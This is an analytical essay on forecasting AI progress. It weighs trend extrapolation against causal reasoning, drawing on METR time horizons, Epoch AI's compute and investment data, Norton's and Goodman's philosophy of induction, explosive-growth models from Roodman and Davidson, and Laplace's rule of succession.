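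Alexander takes up the objection in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, also from May 2026. Some critics hold that large language models can never become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, and infer that AGI is too far off to worry about. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, expects AGI to come from a kind of deep learning other than language models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks it will combine deep learning with other ideas. Alexander grants for the sake of argument that language models are not enough, and asks how long the missing idea would take to find. He traces the path to today's models through neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer design behind language models in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. Using Lindy's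 law again, he estimates a 25% chance of an advance as big as the transformer within three years, and a 25% chance of one as big as deep learning within five.

He expects the real wait to be shorter. Easy discoveries run out, but the number of researchers has been growing at an unprecedented rate, which should at least make up for that. The transformer took five years to become useful in ChatGPT, but most of that time went into building up computing power. Developers now have that computing power, so a new idea would not need as long.

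These estimates count against being sure that AGI is far away, but they don't support expecting a steady trend. The same rule that gives a 25% chance within three years gives a median wait of nine years. If language models stopped improving tomorrow, a nine-year wait for their successor would be a long stall. The list of landmarks also has a gap of over 40 years. Its latest entries are only two years apart, but recent advances may look larger now than they will in a few decades.

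Alexander also argues that new paradigms have proved useful when an old one stopped turning extra computing power into better results. While language models still improve with scale, he says, the leading companies have no reason to risk money on alternatives. If scaling stopped working, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies tried out proposals they already had, after which progress would resume from where it had stopped. If he is right, invention would speed up when it was needed, so past gaps between paradigms would be a poor guide to future ones.

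Alexander's account of how companies behave is plausible, but it assumes that one of the untried proposals is a good enough replacement. One reader replied that the companies were already working hard on every available approach because they were racing each other to AGI. If so, they have fewer untried ideas than Alexander supposes. The reader still agreed that researchers would put their full effort into the search only once scaling reached some kind of limit.

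Another of Alexander's readers divided the burden between sceptics and the companies. Sceptics have to explain why a sequence that ran from simple chatbots through web search and reasoning to agents should stop there, while the companies have to keep delivering. For forecasts of a year or two, when current techniques may still have room to improve, most of the burden seems to fall on the sceptics. Someone whose forecast depends on several inventions nobody has made yet, however, is assuming that inventions will keep arriving at the old rate, and has only a handful of large ones from which to estimate that rate.

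### Limits the defenders accept

None of these writers claims that growth is unlimited. Aschenbrenner argued that the current decade is using up one-time gains. Developers went from spending a million dollars on training a model to planning clusters worth $100 billion or more, and a trillion dollars is close to the most the economy could support. Chip designers can specialise chips for AI only once. After the early 2030s he expected "a slow slog", with progress several times slower, and thought that if AGI hadn't arrived within five to ten years it might be a long way out.

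In *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a METR researcher set a much nearer limit, advising against extending the lines much past a horizon of one work-month, or about 167 hours. Beyond that, AI systems that automate parts of AI research would probably speed up progress, while shortages might slow the growth of computing power around 2030. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5.3 hours. If horizons grew from there at METR's three doubling times, they would reach one work-month between early 2027 and mid-2028.

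## The case for reasoning from causes instead of a default

The METR researcher's two reasons for stopping at one work-month, automated research and a shortage of computing power, come from outside METR's chart. Each would change the conditions that produced the chart's line. People who hold the third position start from those conditions. They think forecasters need a default only when they know nothing specific about a case, and they point out that people know a good deal about AI, such as how many chips its developers buy, what the chips cost and how long a power plant takes to build.

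### Facts that license a projection

The philosophical basis for this position comes from Norton's *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), which compares two inferences of the same form. The first is that all samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C because some do, and the second is that all samples of wax melt at 91°C because some do. Chemistry textbooks rely on the first after a few measurements, but nobody should rely on the second. The form can't explain this difference, but the chemistry can. Samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, while "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons.

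Norton concludes that facts about a particular subject, rather than any general rule, justify projecting a pattern, and only within that subject. He applies the same reasoning to fitting curves to data. When a straight line and a gentle curve fit equally well, scientists usually choose the line because it is simpler. But rescaling one of the variables can turn the line into a curve, so the line counts as simpler only if there is already a reason to measure the variables in a particular way. For a system that grows, Norton would prefer an exponential to a fifth-degree polynomial that fits just as well, because exponentials appear in the laws that govern growth.

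Both defaults are general rules of the sort Norton rejects, and so is Lindy's law. By his account, projecting METR's straight line is justified only if something about AI development makes the time horizon grow by a steady percentage. One candidate is a loop in which better models bring in revenue, the revenue buys more chips, and the chips are used to train better models. While the loop runs at a constant strength, growth should be exponential. If the loop meets a limit, that reason for projecting the line disappears, however long the line has lasted.

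Daniel Steel's *The Facts of the Matter* (2005), a reply to Norton, objects that the main disputes about induction are about judgments of its proper standards and aims, not facts about the case. Similarly, two people can agree on every figure about chips and electricity and still disagree about whether missing an AI upheaval is worse than raising a false alarm. That disagreement should affect how much evidence each of them demands before acting, but it gives neither a reason to change the probability itself. Norton's advice on estimating that probability, which is to reduce the risk in a projection by learning more facts, therefore still holds.

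### Computing power and the money that buys it

The computing power used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that measures the inputs to AI. The total computing power available for such training is growing more slowly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total grew about fourfold a year through 2025 and that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled that year. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023.

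Training runs can grow faster than the world's total computing power for a while by using a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI chips, weighted by power, at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they started at 20% and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's stock tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. After that they could grow only as fast as the whole industry. Progress could continue, because existing chips keep working, new ones are better, and researchers can still train new models with a fixed amount of computing power.

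The industry could also grow faster, but that would be very expensive. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together, these give about 2.2 times as much new computing power each year (1.7 × 1.3), close to the growth Epoch measures. To sustain fourfold growth, spending would have to more than double every year. Total spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. If it were $1 trillion in 2027 and only doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch thinks growth like that is possible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

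AI companies have not run out of money yet. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 projection that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would need other sources of funds. But an Epoch case study of Anthropic from August 2026 judged financing unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

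Time may limit compute scaling more than money does. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that investors will expand in steps, checking the results of each before deciding on the next, rather than commit a trillion dollars at once to something with uncertain returns. Each step takes longer than the last because it requires the developer to build more of the supply chain.

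| What the developer needs | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

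Epoch's best guess was that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of lead time. OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 2.2-fold in the year to mid-2025. At that rate, a developer would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay it to around 2035. Epoch acknowledged that the effect could be much smaller and that companies can sometimes beat the usual schedule. xAI, for example, built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when a project of that size typically takes one to two years.

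So far OpenAI's spending has gone the other way. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The argument applies most strongly at scales nobody has reached, so one company's budget doesn't refute it. But the budget does show that a forecast based on causes can get the direction right and still be early, as people who predict a bend by looking at a curve often are.

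### Electricity, chips, data and algorithms

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* concluded that developers could probably train a model with about 2 × 10^29 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of a chip's arithmetic) by 2030. Electricity would be the first constraint and chip manufacturing the second. Epoch's newer report, *AI in 2030* (2025), extends current trends and projects models that use 1,000 times as much computing power as the largest of its day and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a thousandfold increase would be 5 × 10^29. That is 2.5 times the amount Epoch had thought feasible, but at fivefold growth a year, the difference is about seven months. The study of bottlenecks and the trend forecast therefore nearly agree until about 2030.

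Electricity becomes a problem sooner at a single site. The Decoder, summarising the 2024 analysis, gives 1–5 gigawatts as the likely local supply for a training run by 2030, and 2–45 gigawatts for a run spread across several regions. The record power capacity of a single data centre has been doubling every ten months. At that rate, a 1.1-gigawatt site, about the size of the one Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana, would pass 5 gigawatts in under two years. Developers who want to stay on the trend will therefore have to link distant sites, which they have so far done only for smaller models.

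Data centres take years to build, so analysts can identify the next few before they open. Epoch AI used satellite images, permits and company announcements to find that the computing power of the largest site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. From what was under construction, it forecast that nothing would be meaningfully larger than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips in January 2028, somewhat below the 5 million or so that the fitted trend gives. A forecaster with only the past record could not have predicted the flat stretch or the jump after it.

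In its 2024 analysis, Epoch named two limits on chip production: advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into one unit, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Factories need years to add capacity, but supply has kept rising quickly. The total computing power of the Google AI chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

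Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that the use of AI models seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to run them, and the price of renting a chip rose by about 30% during the first months of 2026. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic's subscribers began to use up their allowances faster at peak hours. A shortage like this makes investors less likely to lose interest soon, but it also leaves developers with fewer spare chips for training.

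Analysts disagree most about training data. Epoch considers the shortage surmountable, because developers can generate text artificially and use images, audio and video. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, is more pessimistic, suggesting that the supply of text will plausibly fall somewhat short at 2026 levels of computing power and probably fall far short at the levels of 2028–2030. *Slowdown After 2028* considers this shortage together with the limit on money. It forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, with no untapped natural text to compensate, so matching the scaling of the six years after ChatGPT would take another 20 to 25 years. If training compute now grows fivefold a year, the slower rate would be about 1.5- to 1.7-fold a year. That would still be fast for most industries, but anyone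 who had projected the old rate would be badly wrong within two or three years.

Algorithms are the hardest input to measure. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level, a range too wide to extrapolate with any confidence. On a narrower measure, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while the underlying computing power grew 2.6-fold, so chips and software together delivered about 1.8 times as much agent work per unit of computing power.

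Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments on chips, so slower growth in computing power would probably slow algorithmic progress as well. Someone who forecasts the two separately and multiplies the results would underestimate the slowdown.

### AI research done by AI

The main reason to expect the trend to steepen is that AI systems may take over part of the work of improving AI. The AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", built this feedback loop into its forecasting model in 2025. The model uses a multiplier for the speed of algorithmic research relative to 2024, which starts at about 1.1 and rises as progress accumulates. It averages this with a second multiplier for computing power, which stays at 1 because better algorithms don't make chips arrive sooner. In one version, removing the loop made a forecaster's median date for superhuman AI programmers about four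 years later.

The size of the effect depends on what limits researchers. Suppose AI makes all algorithmic research ten times as fast. The average of 10 and 1 is 5.5, so overall progress is 5.5 times as fast. Now suppose researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments to finish, and AI makes only the other half ten times as fast. Work that used to take 100 days now takes 50 days of waiting and 5 days of other work, so research goes only 1.8 times as fast and overall progress 1.4 times. Two forecasters who make these different assumptions could agree on how good AI is at programming but disagree on whether faster programming lets researchers use fewer or smaller experiments.

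Researchers are certainly using AI tools. Epoch reported in October 2026 that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's own researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. A year of that growth would multiply spending about 4,000-fold, so the rate can't last long. The figure also measures usage, not how much faster researchers make discoveries. Mathematics offers some evidence about results. In August 2026, 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, but only 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Mathematicians rarely need large computing clusters, so AI may help them sooner than it helps researchers who have to wait for chips.

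### Slowing down on purpose

Companies and governments can also decide to slow AI development. Epoch AI lists tight regulation among the developments that could break its trends, along with a change in investors' mood, supply bottlenecks and the automation of research. Past capability trends are a particularly poor guide to decisions to slow down, because people would make them in response to abilities that earlier systems did not have, and may have more reason to make them the longer the trend continues.

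A short pause slows progress much less than a lasting cut in the growth rate. Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months. If every leading developer stopped for three months and then carried on as before, each later milestone would arrive three months late, and the horizon on any later date would be about 40% shorter. The loss might be smaller in practice, since builders would keep installing chips during the pause. If regulation instead halved the growth rate for three years, the horizon would grow 23-fold rather than 512-fold.

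The effect of a pause also depends on who takes part. OpenAI and Anthropic held less than a fifth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so a pause by those two alone would leave most of it with other companies. A government crash programme with enough political will behind it might instead speed up progress by shortening the lead times for data centres and power plants.

Decisions by companies and governments about whether to hold back AI are the weakest part of any causal forecast. An analyst can count the data centres under construction but has no equivalent measure of political will. The analyst has to start from a base rate, how often companies and governments have held back profitable technologies in the past, and judge how closely AI resembles those cases.

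### Defaults inside causal models

Causal reasoning has its clearest advantage in forecasting abilities that AI does not have yet. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. But a task that no system can do has no starting value to extrapolate from. He reprints a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do. The table omits question answering, programming, image generation and mathematics, which were among AI's best-known abilities nine years later. Someone extrapolating from the systems of 2016 would have expected cheaper and more accurate versions of them.

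Erdil instead asks what it would take to match the human brain. By his estimate, a person's brain performs about 10^24 operations by age 30, and developers had passed that amount in training about two years before he wrote. They still lack an equally good learning algorithm. Evolution found one through a search that used far fewer than 10^45 operations, and AI developers have used between 10^26 and 10^30 so far. Erdil assumes that the amount they will need is equally likely to fall at any order of magnitude in between. If their total computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover 3 of the 15 orders of magnitude between 10^30 and 10^45, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, but adds that the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

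The 20% comes from assuming that every order of magnitude is equally likely, and no fact about brains or chips supports that choice. If every operation were equally likely to complete the search, the chance by 2030 would be about one in a trillion. Erdil's assumption is much more sensible, but he adopted it as a default because he had no way to narrow the range. Norton made the same point about curves, where the answer depends on the scale one chooses and only facts can justify the choice.

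More detailed models leave more places for defaults to enter. The simpler of the AI Futures Project's two 2025 models started with an 80% time horizon (the task length at which AI succeeds four times in five) of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to an exponential curve and about 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On the faster curve, the time needed for n doublings is:

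t = 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

t stays below 45 months however large n becomes, so the horizon becomes infinite within four years. The starting horizon hardly matters. A system that began at 15 nanoseconds would need 36 doublings to reach 17 minutes, which would take 44 months, and it would pass every longer horizon within the next month. The limit depends only on the initial doubling time and the 10% reduction with each doubling. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, the limit would be 90 months.

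The forecasters had reasons to expect some acceleration. Growth had recently been faster, and they thought the step from one-week to one-year tasks might require fewer new skills than the step from one hour to one week. But neither reason implies the 10% figure, which the original model treated as certain. The two main forecasters also disagreed about what time horizon a superhuman programmer would need. One chose a month and a half and the other ten years, an 80-fold difference.

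A critic who rebuilt the model from its code found that the data could not settle such questions. Two curves with three adjustable parameters each fitted METR's 11 data points almost equally well, but one projected an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. The model also implied that AI research was already about 66% faster than in 2022, while one of its forecasters had guessed 3–30%.

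The AI Futures Project paid the critic a $500 bounty and promised several corrections, but maintained that superhuman programmers by 2027 were a serious possibility. A revised version, which treated the 10% as uncertain among other changes, pushed one forecaster's dates back by about two years. The group also asked what better model people should use to make decisions. The critic declined to offer one and recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty, but agreed with METR's decision to fit only a plain exponential, which is the trend default, to so few points.

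## What counts as no change

A forecaster using either default expects more of the same, but people disagree about what "the same" means. A quantity can keep its level, its growth rate or its acceleration, and each gives a different forecast. Suppose a measure was 1 two years ago, 2 a year ago and is 8 now. Next year it will be 8 if its level holds, 32 if it quadruples again, and 64 if its growth factor doubles again, from four to eight.

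| What stays constant | Next year | The year after |
|---|---|---|
| The level (8) | 8 | 8 |
| The yearly gain (6) | 14 | 20 |
| The growth rate (fourfold) | 32 | 128 |
| The acceleration (the yearly multiple itself doubles) | 64 | 1,024 |

All four forecasters can claim to assume nothing new. The top row is the no-change forecast, and the third row is the trend forecast. The bottom row resembles the AI Futures Project's faster curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

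People often switch between meanings of "no change" without noticing. Someone who expects the economy to carry on as usual until 2050 means it will keep growing by 2% or 3% a year, not stay at its present size. This is a no-change forecast for the growth rate but a trend forecast for output. Much of the case for expecting little from AI therefore already relies on a trend continuing.

### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that past observations always fit more than one regularity. His example uses an invented colour word, "grue". An object is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, say 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, so every one of them is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the record equally well, but if the second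 is true, an emerald first dug up in 2030 will be blue rather than green.

Nobody expects a blue emerald, but the examined emeralds can't be the whole reason, because they fit both statements. "Grue" may seem rigged because its definition mentions a date, but Goodman argued that which words look simple depends on which words people start with. He introduced a second word, "bleen", which swaps the two colours. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need the date to define "green": an object is green if it is grue and someone examines it before 2030, or if it is bleen and nobody does. Goodman's solution was to project the terms that people have long used in successful predictions.

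Growth curves raise the same problem. A forecast that METR's time horizon will double every four months until the end of 2027 and then stop growing fits METR's data as well as a forecast of unbroken doubling. Defenders of the trend can reasonably ask why growth should stop at that moment. But growth often levels off, whereas emeralds have never changed colour on a set date, so predicting that growth will slow at some unknown time is much less contrived than "grue".

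Goodman's solution rules out "grue", but it gives little help in choosing between constant levels, constant growth rates and rising growth rates, because all three have a long record of use in forecasting. Facts about the subject could decide between them, as Norton argues, but people know too little about the causes of AI progress to choose that way. In practice the choice often depends on which scale a forecaster uses and how far back the data go.

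### A straight line and an exponential

The Epoch Capabilities Index, an alternative to METR's time horizon, combines results from many tests into a single score. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Epoch AI puts the gain since April 2024 at about 15 points a year, which is linear growth. Over much of the same period, METR's time horizon has grown exponentially, doubling every three or four months.

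The two results don't conflict. Both measures use item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able each test-taker is and how difficult each question is. METR's formula for the chance of success can be rearranged to show this:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β·log H − β·log t

If β is the same for every system, β·log H depends only on the AI system and acts as its ability, while β·log t depends only on the task and acts as its difficulty. If ability rises by a constant amount each year, log H also rises by a constant amount, so H, measured in hours, grows exponentially.

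Linear progress on one measure can be the same forecast as exponential progress on another, though people sometimes treat the linear forecast as cautious and the exponential one as bold. Someone who expects the index to keep gaining 15 points a year probably also expects time horizons to keep multiplying, so expecting the horizon to gain the same number of hours every year means forecasting slower growth in ability.

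A percentage growth rate has no meaning for the index, because the index's zero point is a convention. Going from 150 to 167 looks like growth of 11%, but if Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the same improvement would look like growth of 34%. Hours have a true zero, so both the yearly gain and the growth rate make sense for a time horizon. That makes the horizon easier to interpret, but as Nguyen and Fithian point out, the index can draw on many more tests because its results don't have to be in human time.

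Even the index's current linear trend dates only from about April 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90% faster after that month than before, so the earlier gain was about 8 points a year. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have predicted only about half of the later gain.

### When a tenfold jump is a small step

METR's formula treats each doubling of task length as an equal step in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by replacing the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, shared by all 26 AI systems. The curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, which is why a tenfold jump from a 3-minute horizon was much easier for AI than a tenfold jump from 30 minutes. They think an increase in horizon from 4 to 15 minutes may be a very small improvement.

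To check that the flexible curve did more than fit old data better, they divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group's results from the other four. Their estimates beat the standard method on all 12 accuracy measures they used. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual systems the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

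They then estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it to hours. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than their corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore record ability well even where its values in minutes are misleading. This supports the trend default, because the chart's steady line doesn't depend on the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

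It also creates a problem for anyone who extends the chart to weeks or months. Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason to expect the roughly straight relationship to hold for tasks longer than METR's, which run up to about 30 hours. If ability kept rising at a constant rate but each doubling of task length beyond a day added twice as much difficulty as it does for shorter tasks, a four-month doubling time would become eight months, and AI progress would appear to slow on the chart. If the curve went flat again, horizons would rise sharply with little gain in ability.

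Forecasters face a similar choice when they extrapolate from effort. Suppose AI researchers judge that their field has covered 5% of the distance to human-level AI in twenty years. At that pace, the remaining 95% would take 380 years. But if the researchers' computing power grew a thousandfold over those twenty years, continuing as before would mean multiplying it by a thousand another 19 times, or by 10^57, which no economy could supply. A forecaster has to choose between constant progress and constant growth in effort, and the 380-year estimate depends on the unstated assumption that constant progress requires constant growth in effort.

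### Two centuries or twelve thousand years

The same choice arises in forecasting the world economy, over a much longer period. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy compares two records in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). Income per person in the richest economies has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, with no sign of speeding up. But growth in world output has accelerated over the last 10,000 years. It took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% a year to 0.3%, and only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. If the next tenfold rise comes faster still, growth will reach 30% a year within decades. Davidson calls anything above that rate explosive growth.

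Someone who expects 2% growth until 2100 is holding the growth rate constant, while someone who expects 30% is holding something like the acceleration constant. Davidson thought near-term forecasts should rely on the shorter record, which has better data, and forecasts for later decades should give more weight to the longer one.

His colleague David Roodman worked out what the long record implies. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, starts with an output of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, which assumes 4 million people living on $400 a year each, and ends with $73.6 trillion in 2019. (Both figures are in 1990 dollars.) The record fits a power law, a curve on which output depends on how many years remain before some final date. With a final date of 2047, output reaches $500 trillion when ten years remain and $30.7 quadrillion when one year remains, a 61-fold rise. From these points,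 the growth rate comes to:

growth rate ≈ 1.8 ÷ (years left until 2047)

That gives growth of 1.8% a year in 1947, about 6% in 2019, 30% around 2041, and an infinite rate in 2047. Roodman added random shocks to allow for events like the Black Death, and estimated a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95% range of 16 years on either side. Karnofsky summarises the projection as explosive growth by 2043–2065.

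Roodman takes the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model stops being accurate beyond a certain point, not as a realistic forecast. He also reads it as evidence that the economy's long-run course is unstable and could lead to a boom or a collapse. Under the model, the chance that output never explodes is 1 in 10^69, but that figure holds only if the model's equation is right, which is the main thing in doubt.

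Theory gives some support for acceleration. In an example from Roodman, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology. If it doubles the first three, output doubles. If it also doubles its technology, everything it has becomes twice as productive, so output quadruples. The larger output funds larger investments, so in the next generation every input triples and output grows ninefold. Growth speeds up because everyone can use a new idea at once, while only one person at a time can use a tool.

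Davidson explains why growth stopped accelerating. For most of history, more ideas led to more output, which fed more people, who had more ideas. Around 1880, people in richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose, which broke the loop. AI that could replace human workers might restart it, because extra output would pay for more AI workers. On this account, the long record shows what might happen if such AI arrived but is little help in predicting when, so it is not independent evidence that growth will explode by the 2040s.

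Davidson also thinks the constant rate needs explaining. The number of researchers has grown exponentially while the growth rate of income per person has stayed steady, which suggests that ideas are getting harder to find. If population growth slows, the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly too, and so will incomes. He found no convincing theoretical reason to expect exponential growth to last until 2100. A forecast of 2% a year for the rest of the century is therefore a substantial claim, even though it looks neutral.

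He concluded that explosive growth and stagnation are both plausible. He put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI arriving in time at more than 30%, and the chance that it would then cause explosive growth at more than a third, which makes the chance of explosive growth this century more than 10%.

### Objections to the long record

Roodman's own tests provide some of the strongest evidence against steady acceleration. He fitted his model to data up to 1700 and used it to predict output in 1820. Actual output was higher than in about 95% of his simulations, and his forecasts for 1870 and 1913 were also far too low. At all four data points since 1990, however, output was lower than the model predicted. A model of smooth acceleration therefore missed both the size of the industrial revolution and the steadiness of recent growth.

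Davidson similarly points out that models of this kind imply the world economy should already be growing at about 7% a year, but growth averaged about 3.5% over the previous 20 years. He built a version that starts from the actual rate, and it predicts explosive growth about 40 years later. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and projected, evidently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

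A common objection is that 30% growth is far outside experience, since even China never sustained more than 10%. Davidson replies that the same argument would have ruled out the 0.3% growth of 1400 and the 3% growth of 1900, because each was higher than any rate before it. Growth can leave its old range, but this took centuries each time, so a forecaster who predicted growth within that range would have been right in most decades.

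Another objection is that if explosive growth were coming, signs of it should already be visible. The economist William Nordhaus ran seven tests for such signs on American data up to about 2014. Five pointed away from explosive growth, and the other two pointed towards it, but too slowly for it to arrive before around 2100. Davidson lowered his probability of explosive growth before 2040 but hardly changed it for 2050 to 2100, because he didn't know how early the signs should appear.

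The ancient figures are also uncertain enough that growth may not have accelerated between 5000 BCE and 1500. In that case growth would have risen in a few sudden jumps, which are harder to extrapolate than a smooth curve. A few essential tasks that AI could not do might also hold back the whole economy. Davidson thought it less than 50% likely that some bottleneck would prevent 30% growth, but stressed that he had spent little time on the question.

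Economists who forecast growth mostly expect a constant rate. In the most thorough survey Davidson could find, every expert thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. But the survey gave them growth figures for 1900 to 2000 and none for earlier years, so the historical period for comparison was already chosen for them.

The conservative forecast is not always the "outside view", though the outside view usually sounds like the conservative choice. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used "outside view" for forecasts from base rates and "inside view" for forecasts from the details of a case. Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, treats the forecast that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less as the inside view, because it rests on details such as slowing population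 growth. He tests it against an outside view that uses data since 10,000 BCE or earlier.

### Karnofsky's angles on the burden of proof

Karnofsky wrote his 2021 essay to work out why forecasts of transformative AI strike people as too wild to believe. He suspected that the reaction usually comes from a simple way of judging how likely a claim is, such as judging a startup by how few become like Google. He then considered how heavy a burden of proof several such ways of judging AI would place on his own forecast. He gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

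One argument for giving this century a low starting probability of being the most important is that few centuries can be. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, there will be tens of millions of centuries, and the chance that this is the one falls below 1 in 10 million. Karnofsky starts from about 1 in 1,000 instead. He reasons that if humanity has a 10% chance of launching a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 100 centuries, each of those centuries has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being the decisive one. This makes the starting probability about 10,000 times higher without using any evidence about AI. His argument that we live very early in history is a good reason to reject the first count, but someone who doubts that humanity will ever fill the galaxy has no reason to accept the second.

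Karnofsky uses Roodman's projection of economic growth to argue that recent steady growth could be a temporary pause. He presents it as a check on the burden of proof rather than as his main forecast. That limit is sensible, since the projected acceleration may depend on the AI whose arrival he is trying to predict.

He thinks the argument from past hype adds little to the burden of proof. He also considers the objection that people throughout history have claimed enormous importance for their causes and most were wrong, and he answers that readers should judge whether the arguments for this cause are better. He thinks no expert consensus contradicts or supports his claims, because no field of experts studies them.

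He objects to most of these angles because some people will presumably live in the most important century, and he distrusts any reasoning that would reliably lead them to conclude that they don't. This is a fair objection to people who refuse to consider such claims at all, but a weaker one to someone who starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and is willing to revise it. That person would be wrong at first in the one important century but could change their mind as evidence came in.

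### Laplace's rule and the years of failure

The remaining approach estimates the chance of AGI in the next few decades from the failure to build it so far. Karnofsky took his 8% starting probability for 2036 from this approach. The mathematics comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen on each of the last n days. His answer, the rule of succession, is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). This is the share of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

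To apply the rule to AGI, treat every year of research as a trial that can succeed or fail. In a more general version, the first year has a 1/N chance of success. After n failed years, the chance for the next year is 1/(N + n). The chance of another failure is therefore (N + n − 1)/(N + n) in the next year, (N + n)/(N + n + 1) in the year after, and so on. When you multiply these fractions, almost everything cancels, and the chance of at least one success in the next m years is:

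m ÷ (N + n + m − 1)

People usually date the start of AI research to a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, so in 2021 there had been 65 failed years, with 15 left until 2036. Laplace's own rule sets N at 2, which gives a probability of 15 ÷ 81, or about 19%. If N is 300, the probability is 15 ÷ 379, or about 4%. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, counts 64 failed years and 16 to come, which gives 20% and 4% for the same two values of N.

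He rejects the 20% because setting N at 2 implies that researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years, which is implausible given how long ambitious projects take. The rule's results also depend on how long a trial lasts. The 91% becomes 99% if each trial lasts a month instead of a year, and 83% if each lasts two years.

Davidson therefore chose the first-year chance by comparing AGI with other cases, such as ambitious technologies that a scientific field was explicitly trying to build. He listed 11 of these, which took a median of 75 years. He settled on a range between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 in the middle, and called all his arguments for it fairly weak. This choice affects the forecast far more than the record of failure does. Starting from 1 in 300, 65 years without success lower the yearly chance only to 1 in 365. Decades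 of failed attempts are therefore a fairly weak reason to doubt that AGI will arrive in the next 15 years. By Davidson's reckoning, anyone who puts AGI by 2036 below about 5% must have thought from the beginning that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

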